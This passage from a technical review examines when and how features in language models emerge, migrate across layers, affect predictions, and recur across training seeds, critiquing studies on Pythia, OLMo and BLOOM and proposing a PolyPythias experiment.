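$$m_t = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e^{S_{\ell,t}}}{\sum_\ell e^{S_{\ell,t}}}.$$

A feature's drift is roughly its average layer position over the last 5% of the epochs in which it is active, minus its average over the first 5%. A feature has *migrated* if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread across many layers. It is *stable* if it drifts by less than half a layer and at least 70% of its weighted activity is within one layer of its main position.

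At most 4% of the features from any one reference point migrated towards deeper layers. Migration towards earlier layers was more common, especially among features from the first part of training. In the regions with the strongest movement, features drifted an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. Features found at epoch 1, for instance, mostly moved from layers 3–5 to layers 1–3. Features in early layers stabilised later and less fully than those in deep layers, although many remained detectable for a long time.

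When a feature moves towards the input, the model can detect it after fewer layers, which leaves more layers to build on it. The main directions of movement were similar for both datasets, but the features that moved towards the input came mostly from early layers on ImageNet-1k and from later layers on Mixed 10. Movement towards the input had no clear relation to whether a feature responded to one class, a group of classes or something else.

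Under this definition, a feature can count as having migrated even if its best layer never changes. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights $e^S$ differ by less than a factor of three, and a weak layer that passes the cut-off counts almost as much as a strong one. In the following example, the cut-off is 0.4, and a dash marks a score below it.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Position |
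|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 6.88 |
| End | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | – | – | 5.12 |

The feature is easiest to detect in layer 6 throughout, yet its average position drifts 1.75 layers towards the input. An average drift of 2.5 layers is harder to explain this way unless many features were spread across layers. A feature's position also restricts its movement, because features from the last layer can only move towards the input. Tracking each feature's best layer alongside its average position would show how many migrations are real.

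The study covers one small model with one training run per dataset. Its checkpoints are also too far apart to show the earliest changes, since an epoch of ImageNet-1k takes about 625 steps at the study's batch size. In Pythia, feature directions turn most sharply within the first two thousand steps.

The Pythia studies of drift follow each feature within a single layer, so a feature that moves between layers could be miscounted as a new one. If a feature first formed in layer 8 and later became detectable in layer 5, it would appear as new in the layer 5 dictionary, even though the model already represented it.

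## When do new features start to affect what the model predicts?

A feature's firing pattern can settle before the feature has any effect on predictions, because training also changes the later layers and the readout. To find when a feature starts to affect predictions, researchers remove features at several checkpoints, or estimate what removal would do, and record the change in the output. Most of these studies use subject–verb agreement, where the right answer is easy to identify.

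### Indirect effects and RelIE

Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut developed a measure for this in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Each test item is an unfinished sentence such as "The octopi", with a correct next token ("have") and a wrong one ("has"). They score the model on input $x$ by

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x),$$

which is negative when the model prefers the correct token. At a score of −2, the correct token is about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one. The *indirect effect* of feature $i$ is the change in the score when its activation $z_i$ is set to zero:

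$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid z_i = 0) - m(x).$$

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the model choose correctly.

Removing 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimate all the effects together with *integrated gradients*. They scale the feature activations down towards zero in ten steps, compute the slope of $m$ at each step, and multiply the average slope by the change in $z_i$:

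$$\text{IE}_i \approx -z_i \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\right|_{\alpha z}, \qquad \alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9.$$

The *relative indirect effect*, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect, ignoring signs. For three checkpoints it is

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{\left(|\text{IE}_i^{1}|,\; |\text{IE}_i^{2}|,\; |\text{IE}_i^{3}|\right)}{|\text{IE}_i^{1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{2}| + |\text{IE}_i^{3}|}.$$

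Suppose the score on an item is −0.5 after 1 billion training tokens, −2.0 after 4 billion and −3.0 after 286 billion. The table shows the effect of removing three made-up features.

| Feature removed | New scores | Indirect effects | RelIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.1, −1.7, −2.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Plural nouns | −0.5, −1.2, −1.8 | 0, 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Newlines | −1.0, −2.0, −2.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

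The "-ists" feature affects predictions mostly at the first checkpoint, and the plural feature mostly at the last. The newline feature makes predictions worse early in training and better later, but its RelIE values are the same as those of a feature that helps equally at both times.

RelIE also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose the model becomes more confident between two checkpoints, and this doubles every feature's effect. A feature's RelIE would then be split one third to the first checkpoint and two thirds to the second, instead of evenly, even though the feature matters no more relative to other features than before.

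To check the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each subtask one at a time. The ratio of a feature's effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both Pythia and OLMo. This mainly shows that the gradient estimate works, because RelIE for two checkpoints is $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the gradient estimate of this ratio.

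Relative decoder norms correlated with the measured ratios at 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, so a feature's norm is a fair guide to when it affects agreement, at least among the most important features. The norm can be a poor guide early in training. For one subtask, the correlation between 128 million and 1 billion tokens was only 0.32.

### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, using checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. Pythia's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Their main Pythia crosscoder covers the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

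They then described the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint from the texts that activate them. The annotators didn't see the RelIE values, so they couldn't read more grammar into a feature because it was important late. Some examples from Pythia:

| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
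| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In Pythia, features for particular words and word pieces lose influence during training, while features for grammatical classes gain influence. OLMo shows a similar trend over a much longer run. One exception is newline detectors, which are among the features most specific to the last checkpoint in both models. Another is OLMo's feature for nouns formed from verbs, which matters only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, whereas a similar feature in Pythia matters mostly at the end.

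The important features also keep changing after accuracy levels off. Of the 24 features on Pythia's list, seven are specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and nine to the one at 286 billion, although accuracy barely changes between the two. Among the top 100 features, more are shared by both checkpoints.

Some of this turnover may come from the crosscoder, which uses an L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues showed that such crosscoders can split one shared feature into entries that each seem specific to one model. OLMo's list may include an example. It has a feature for regular plural nouns with a RelIE of (1, 0, 0), another with the same description at (0, 1, 0), and a third for plural countable objects at (0, 0.29, 0.71). The model may have replaced one plural feature with another, or it may have had the same one throughout. Minder and colleagues' test, which fits a feature's vector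 from one model to the other model's activations, could distinguish these cases.

### Do languages come to share features?

Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens and concluded that features for single languages merge into multilingual ones. For example, a detector for English main verbs has most of its effect at 6 billion tokens (0.78, compared with 0.14 at 55 billion and 0.07 at 341 billion). A feature for relative pronouns such as "que", "that" and "who" has about the same effect at all three checkpoints.

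Much of the change seems to happen before 6 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of the run. In a crosscoder comparing the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, five of the six important features specific to the earlier checkpoint respond only to French or only to English, while all the labelled features specific to the later one cover at least four languages. This fits what Inaba and colleagues found in their Japanese-English model, where meanings formed within each language first. The comparison doesn't show that any particular French and English features merged, because the multilingual features could have formed separately while the older ones faded.

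The researchers also counted how many of the ten features most important for number agreement each pair of languages shares. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens. It was clearly higher at 341 billion, even though accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion.

Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and parentheses. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that these languages keep their own features because their agreement rules are more complex. A Hindi verb, for example, can agree with its object as well as its subject, depending on the verb's aspect. Another possible reason is the amount of data, since the crosscoder's training text was 35% English but only 5% Arabic and 2% Hindi, in line with BLOOM's own training mix. The model therefore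 had less chance to learn these languages, and the crosscoder was less likely to form dictionary entries for them. Training a crosscoder on equal amounts of each language would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

### A few dozen features are enough for agreement

Ge and colleagues followed agreement through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, using their crosscoder with 98,304 features. They compared sentences such as "The teachers near the desk" with versions in which the subject has the other number. Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The attribution of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$ is

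$$\text{attr}_i^t = \left(z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = \left(z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\right)\left(g^t \cdot d_i^t\right),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered sentence, $d_i^t$ is the feature's decoder vector, and $g^t$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the layer's activation. In practice they average the gradient over ten steps, as Bayazit and colleagues do.

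The second form shows why a feature can start to affect predictions later than it first appears. All checkpoints share the activations $z_i$ (apart from the gate that switches weak features off), so a feature's attribution changes over time when $d_i^t$ or $g^t$ changes. Suppose the activations in the two sentences differ by 2 and the decoder vector $d_i^t$ stays the same. If $g^t \cdot d_i^t$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 because later layers learn to use the feature, its attribution rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

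At checkpoints throughout training, removing the few dozen features with the highest average attribution broke agreement, and keeping only those features restored it. Random sets of the same size were far less effective. The results were similar for two other Pythia seeds and a GPT-2 model.

The same method only partly worked on *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model is given text about Mary and John at the store and has to name the one who receives a drink. Removing the top features damaged performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues think the task also needs features other than those that distinguish the two names.

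For subject-verb agreement, features for plural nouns affected the model's predictions first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk" that separate the subject from its verb. After that, three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. One marks compound subjects and the separating phrases. The other two mark where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other.

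The model could be replacing a rough detector with a better one, or the crosscoder could be splitting one feature over time, as Ge and colleagues observed for repeated text in this same dictionary. Splitting would be more likely if the two phrase-end features merged into one in a smaller dictionary for the same model.

### Removing the long-lived features together

Agreement is a small part of what a model does. Stecher and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary text after removing all the long-lived features, or carriers, from four layers at once. They compared the carriers with two control groups of about the same size. The broad controls have firing patterns that contain those of at least ten other features, but were stable at fewer than four checkpoints. The other controls contain no other feature's firing pattern and were matched by layer and firing rate. The table gives the increase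 in loss in nats at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad controls | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Controls that contain no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the carriers clearly matter more than either control group. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the carriers and the broad controls overlap. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.33 would have a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance. But both removals used the same 32 chunks of text, so comparing them chunk by chunk might give a clearer answer.

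Stecher and colleagues argue that the difference between carriers and broad controls isolates the effect of a feature having lasted. But they matched the broad controls by layer and position in the hierarchy, not by how often or how strongly the features fire. If carriers fire more, removing them would do more damage whatever their history. The order of the two control groups also reverses between the models, so it's unclear whether a broad firing pattern matters by itself.

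The carriers' effect grew during training in Pythia-160M, apart from a dip at step 120,000, and stayed high throughout in Pythia-410M. This fits the idea that later layers come to rely on features that formed early. The growth may also reflect the falling loss, since a model that already predicts badly has less room to get worse.

Almost all of the effect in Pythia-160M comes from the 19 carriers that are hardest to interpret, but its size is uncertain because the interval for removing them runs from 0.06 to 2.55 nats. Many of them fire on byte fragments, which are the pieces of a rare character that the tokenizer has split and that can't be decoded separately. A few chunks with a lot of non-Latin text could therefore explain the wide interval. For the 32 carriers with clearer meanings, the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.17 nats, which gives little reason to think they matter more than ordinary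 features.

The carriers are also hard to identify in advance. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier on firing properties at step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, it had an AUC of 0.80, but only 10.8% of its top 37 choices were future carriers, which is still about nine times better than chance. Its top 370 choices included about 17 of the 37 future carriers.

The evidence that the classifier works on layers it wasn't trained on is partly faulty. It includes a reported AUC of 0.76 for layer 11, but that layer has no carriers, and an AUC can't be computed without positive cases. The classifier also predicts which features will last, not which will affect the loss.

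### The readout is learning too

All these effects are measured after the readout has turned the last hidden state into logits. He and colleagues point out that this makes early dates ambiguous, because the readout is still learning. The logit of token $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $w_v$ is the token's row of the readout. If $h'$ and $w_v'$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the logit has changed by

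$$h' \cdot w_v' - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w_v' - w_v).$$

The first term is zero if only the readout changed, and the second is zero if only the hidden state changed. The logits alone give only the sum of the two terms.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one. The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" if the dot product of the hidden state and $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ is positive.

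| $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ | Plural subject | Singular subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: (−1, 0) | −1 ("is") | −1 ("is") | 50% |
| Later: (−0.2, 1) | 0.8 ("are") | −1.2 ("is") | 100% |

The hidden states are the same in both rows, so a linear probe would have found the subject's number at the first checkpoint, even though the model's output did not show subject-verb agreement until the second.

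He and colleagues tested for such gaps by comparing a probe with the model's own choice between two verbs. They also ran *readout swaps*, which keep the hidden state but replace the readout with one from another checkpoint. The table shows accuracy on agreement. The swap column uses the best readout from any other checkpoint except the last.

| Model and sentence type | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Swapped readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
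|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

At step 512, the hidden states already encode whether the subject is singular or plural, but the models can't yet predict the right verb form. For the first two sentence types, accuracy has risen by step 1,000, so the delay may be shorter than the gap between two checkpoints.

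The swaps also show that a slow readout isn't the whole explanation, because none of the more mature intermediate readouts produced the right verb from the same hidden states. The hidden states probably had to change as well, until the subject's number lay along a direction that the readout could use. Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's remain at the end of training. In sentences like the one about the author, the 6.9B model still chooses the right verb only 75% of the time, while the probe is at 100%.

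Measuring how readout swaps change the loss on ordinary text gives better evidence of a lag. Applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's hidden states lowers the loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and by 0.15 nats at step 512. But only 2.3% of the predictions in this test are in English, while Pythia's training data is about 97% English. On the English predictions, even the best swap lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout raises the loss at step 256 by 0.73 nats. The lag is therefore large mainly for languages that are rare in Pythia's training data.

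Using the final readout at step 1,000 raises Pythia-1B's accuracy on 320 agreement prompts from 0.800 to 0.925, so the example of the keys and the cabinet wasn't just luck. Rotating the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible lowers accuracy to 0.566. This rotation should have helped if the whole space had simply rotated since step 1,000. The directions that matter for agreement seem to have kept much of their orientation near the output.

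### A crosscoder for weights

To find when the readout develops, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights. Each input is one token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints, instead of activations on a text, so the method covers every token in the vocabulary, including rare ones. A feature is a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and its decoder norm measures how far the feature can move those tokens' logits together. The dictionaries explain 81–92% of the variance for the four models studied.

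One score combines six measures of change, such as how far decoder directions rotate and how much norms change, and is high only when all six are high at once. In all three Pythia models, the score peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. Compared with a null in which each measure is shifted in time independently, the peak stands out in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B ($p = 0.005$ for both) and less strongly in Pythia-6.9B ($p = 0.04$). In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaks at 1–3% of training, but that peak could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$).

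The window's edges are approximate because it contains only two saved checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. By simpler measures that don't use a dictionary, the largest change comes slightly earlier, just before step 256 or 512.

The readout also learns word categories around this time. He et al. trained classifiers to tell from a token's row in the readout whether the token belongs to a category such as animals. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and detection improved most between steps 128 and 1,000 for 33 of them.

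A few readout features account for most of the agreement result, as in Ge and colleagues' middle-layer crosscoder. The dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout had an accuracy of 0.900 when applied to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000. Removing eight features lowered accuracy to 0.487, while keeping only those eight raised it to 0.938. The method found no such small set for indirect object identification, but the model couldn't yet do that task at step 1,000.

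### Does a faster readout close the gap?

If the readout's slow start delays what the model can express, making the readout learn faster should shorten the delay. He and colleagues tested this with three of their 31-million-parameter models, which differed only in the readout's learning rate (a quarter of normal, normal or four times normal). These models are too small for a good test of agreement, so they tested the probe and the model's output on identifying which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to.

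The early gap between the probe and the output was larger the more slowly the readout learned. The gap closed by step 1,024 with the normal and fast readouts, and by step 2,048 with the slow one. In the slow run, hidden states from step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. In the fast run, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with that checkpoint's own readout.

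At step 128, the model with the fast readout had a loss 1.20 nats below normal, but all the runs finished with losses within 0.06 nats of each other. The readout's learning rate can therefore change when an ability appears without much effect on the finished model. However, there was only one run per setting, and the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the gradients that train the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the readout.

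The confound matters most for Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia comparison. Their checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is close to step 512, where Pythia-1B's hidden states already encode the subject's grammatical number but the model's predictions on simple agreement are still at chance. A plural feature could be present at that checkpoint but have almost no indirect effect, so its RelIE would make it look specific to 4 billion tokens or later. Repeating the calculation with a probe's score in place of the logits would show which of these features already encoded the subject's number at 1 billion tokens.

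## Do features that settle early also recur in models trained from other seeds?

Most evidence so far comes from following one training run at a time. A feature could settle early in such a run because of the training data, which other runs share, or because of the random starting weights, which differ between runs. Comparing runs with different *model seeds*, which set a language model's starting weights and data order, can help separate these two causes.

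Early, long-lived features may also be universal, meaning that models trained from other seeds contain them too. No published study seems to test this hypothesis directly with sparse dictionaries, although the models needed for a test are public.

### Three kinds of stability

A feature can be stable across the checkpoints of one run, across dictionary seeds for one model, or across model seeds. One kind of stability does not imply another. The made-up features below illustrate this for checkpoints and model seeds.

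| | Other runs contain it | Other runs lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Present from the start | A feature for "Monday", because even an untrained model gives each token its own vector | A feature for a few unrelated tokens whose random starting vectors happened to be similar |
| Appears late | A feature for legal boilerplate, which the data eventually require in every run | A feature for one of several equally good ways to group rare technical terms |

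A dictionary could miss any of these four features, since dictionaries trained on the same model often contain different features. It is also possible for a feature to appear in every dictionary trained on one model but not exist in any other model.

### From universal neurons to universal features

Early work on model seeds compared neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated every neuron in one GPT-2 model with every neuron in four others trained from different seeds. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

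$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right).$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same quantity after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The most common type of universal neuron fires on a single token and occurs mainly in the first two layers.

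Such low rates don't show that features rarely recur, because two models can represent the same feature along directions that don't line up with their neurons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared sparse autoencoder features. It matched each feature in Pythia-160M to the feature in another model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.76 for a Pythia-160M trained from another seed and 0.74 for Mamba, which has a different architecture. For a second set of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model, the average was 0.81.

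Most of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect 1 therefore appears even when the model doesn't change. A new model seed lowers the average by only another 0.05. This is the best evidence that most dictionary features in Pythia aren't specific to one training run, but it has two weaknesses.

The near-perfect matches are mostly features for single tokens, which untrained models already have. A useful baseline would be the best correlations between the features of a trained model and those of an untrained one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this baseline, reporting little similarity between a trained Pythia-70M and a copy with random weights. But its score compares the geometry of paired features, not how well their activations match. Its dictionaries were also weak. Two dictionaries trained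 from different seeds on the same trained model scored only 0.376 on average at matching layers, on a scale where identical dictionaries score 1.

Wang and colleagues also used only fully trained models, so their results can't show when the matching features formed. They did find that features GPT-4o rated as simpler had higher correlations across model seeds. This relation was weaker across dictionary seeds, which suggests that complex features really do differ more between models. Some of the difference may be in degree, since two features can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples.

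### Do different runs develop in the same way?

Van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias suite lets researchers compare whole training runs. It adds 45 runs to Pythia, nine for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with the usual 154 checkpoints per run. Training phases were consistent across runs except in seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, whose loss suddenly spiked.

Training runs can go through the same phases without learning the same things. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between runs peaked around step 1,000 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, then fell to about 0.5. At the peak, a model's agreement with its own final answers was only about 0.5, so what the models shared was partly temporary. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the models probably agreed so much early on because they all started out choosing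 the same wrong answers.

Next-word predictions follow a similar course. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each model size (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025). The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. They moved apart between steps 256 and 2,000, although every run was still improving. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones did not.

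Most emergent features in Pythia start to grow around step 1,000, midway through the period when the runs diverge. This timing does not necessarily count against the hypothesis, because runs can also diverge when they learn the same features in a different order. For example, suppose two contexts, A and B, each have two possible next tokens. The table shows the probability of the correct token.

| | Run 1 (A, B) | Run 2 (A, B) | Average loss | Divergence between runs |
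|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither context learned | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each run has learned one | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Both contexts learned | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

The loss falls throughout, while the divergence rises and then disappears. The larger models roughly follow this pattern, though their predictions don't become identical. Reconvergence at 410M may be slightly stronger than measured, because the five runs include the outlier seed 3.

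The runs agree most on frequent tokens and function words. On rare tokens, their predictions are less alike at the end of training than at the start. Untrained models agree only because they all give every token roughly the same probability, so this drop in agreement is weaker evidence of different features than it seems.

Models trained from different seeds also seem to develop similar internal structure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from four seeds. They estimated how changes to each attention head's weights relate to the loss on individual tokens, then mapped tokens with similar profiles close together. They didn't use sparse dictionaries. The maps had much the same structure in all four runs and developed in similar ways, with some differences. In the main run, the heads that copy repeated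 sequences formed between steps 900 and 17,500 of 50,000, so a mechanism can recur across seeds even if it isn't there at the start of training.

### Does the data fix the timing?

If early features are universal because the data favour them, they should also form at similar times in every run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found this for induction heads. Within each of six training setups, models trained from three seeds formed these heads at nearly the same step. The setups differed in batch size and context length, and one formula based on those two settings predicted the timing well for every seed.

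Other abilities are less predictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes and found that some capabilities appear suddenly, at random points in training, when the model learns the attention patterns that a task depends on. Induction may be more regular because almost any text contains repeated sequences, which give every run a steady signal to learn from. A skill that helps on few tokens could depend more on luck.

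Features may vary in the same way. If so, a feature's emergence time in a single run is a noisy measure of how strongly the data favour it, and a study with one run per model would underestimate any link between early emergence and universality.

### The closest existing test

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed neurons through training in five GPT-2 small models. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with a neuron in another model was above 0.5.

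| Step | Share of training | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 4.74% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 5.56% |
| 300,000 | 75% | 5.71% |

More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. If 80% of those universal at step 100,000 were still universal at step 300,000, they made up about two thirds of the universal neurons at step 300,000 (0.8 × 4.74 / 5.71).

This is consistent with the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because the first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, long after most emergent features start to form. The study also doesn't report how often non-universal neurons keep their firing patterns, so we can't tell whether universal neurons are especially stable.

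Stecher and colleagues have dictionaries from the relevant part of training. When they repeated their analysis from other initialisations, at least 70% of the carriers were again features that already fired broadly when they formed. But they didn't check whether the same carriers reappeared, and it is unclear whether they varied the initialisation of the language models or of the autoencoders.

### Reasons for and against the hypothesis

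The main argument that features that settle early also recur across seeds is that all runs learn from the same data, and models learn simple statistics first. Simple features also match best across seeds and tend to reach their peak strength earlier.

However, complexity correlated only weakly with peak time (0.31) in Ge and colleagues' sample of emergent features. Suppose complexity also correlated with recurrence across model seeds at −0.5. If complexity were the only connection between peak time and recurrence, their correlation would be about 0.31 × −0.5 ≈ −0.15, and peak time would explain only about 2% of the variance in recurrence. Early features could therefore be slightly more universal on average without emergence time being useful for predicting whether a particular feature recurs.

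The main argument against the hypothesis is that the earliest features come from random weights. The randomness affects their directions more than their firing patterns. The vector for "Monday" points in a different direction in every untrained model, but a feature for that vector fires on "Monday" in all of them. Because the models share a tokenizer, single-token features count as both early and universal when judged by firing pattern. A study that included them could confirm the hypothesis without showing anything about learning. Features for accidental groups of tokens would count against the hypothesis, since each run starts with different groups.

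Late features could also be the ones more likely to recur across seeds. The larger models' predictions become more alike late in training, perhaps because late training removes quirks that each run picked up early.

### A test on PolyPythias

All PolyPythias models share a tokenizer, so the same text produces the same token positions in every run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) has already used these runs to track attention heads across nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints, to find out whether similar heads arise at similar times. A test with features could work as follows.

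1. Choose five Pythia-160M runs and one middle layer. Train three dictionaries with different seeds at each of steps 0, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 143,000.
2. Run the same held-out text through every checkpoint and record when each feature fires.
3. For each feature in a final dictionary, look for features in the other final dictionaries whose activations correlate with it at 0.7 or more. Record how often a match exists in dictionaries for the same model, and how often in dictionaries for the other four models.
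4. Date the feature's emergence to the earliest checkpoint of its own run at which at least two of the three dictionaries contain a match.
5. Test whether emergence time predicts recurrence in other models, comparing features with similar firing rates and complexity. Analyse features that already have a match at step 0 separately.

This would take 120 dictionaries. At 300 million tokens each, training them would require 36 billion activation vectors, about 1.4 times as many as Ge and colleagues used for their crosscoder on the same model.

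Emergence time is a better predictor than lifetime, because a feature that appears early has more time to last. Comparing each checkpoint directly with the final feature avoids broken chains of matches. Linear probes could give a second estimate of emergence time that doesn't depend on the early dictionaries.

The dictionary-seed control in step 3 is essential because features that dictionaries recover easily will seem both early and universal, even if the models don't differ. The made-up results below show how the control could change the conclusion.

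| Emergent features | Match in the same model | Match in another model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Late, case 1 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Late, case 2 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

In both cases, early features have more matches in other models. In case 1, dictionary noise accounts for the whole difference, and late features are as universal as early ones. In case 2, late features really are more specific to their own run. The ratio is only a rough correction, so the main analysis should use features that appear in all three of a model's dictionaries.

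Separate dictionaries are the safer choice for the main test, although a single dictionary shared by all the runs would miss fewer matches. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. But the training rewards features that work in every model, so some of that agreement comes from the training itself.

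The hypothesis would be supported if features that emerge early in training recurred in more models than late ones with the same firing rate, complexity and reliability across dictionary seeds. It would fail if the early features recurred in as many models as the late ones, or fewer. If only the features present at step 0 recurred more often, the most likely explanation would be that the models share a tokenizer.

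The same data would show whether matched features emerge in the same order in each run. If they recur but their order varies, the training data determine what the models learn, and chance strongly influences when they learn it.

Comparing PolyPythias models can't show why a feature fails to recur, because each seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. Separating these causes would require some runs that differ only in data order and others that differ only in starting weights.

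## Do pretrained features survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further, either on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) or with rewards for good outputs (*reinforcement learning*). Researchers often study the resulting model with a dictionary they already have. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to conversations with post-trained versions.

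A fixed dictionary works after fine-tuning only if features keep both their firing patterns and their directions. Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settle early in pretraining while directions keep changing. If this continues during fine-tuning, directions should rotate while firing patterns stay the same. The dictionary would then fail even though every feature had survived, as in the weekday example.

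### One dictionary for a whole reinforcement-learning run

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model earned a reward for a correct answer inside the required tags or box. They trained one TopK autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, and then froze it. The activations came from the last token of each prompt. The dictionary for their main layer, layer 27, has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

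They compared the active features at each checkpoint with those of the starting model using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of features active in both}}{\text{number of features active in either}}.$$

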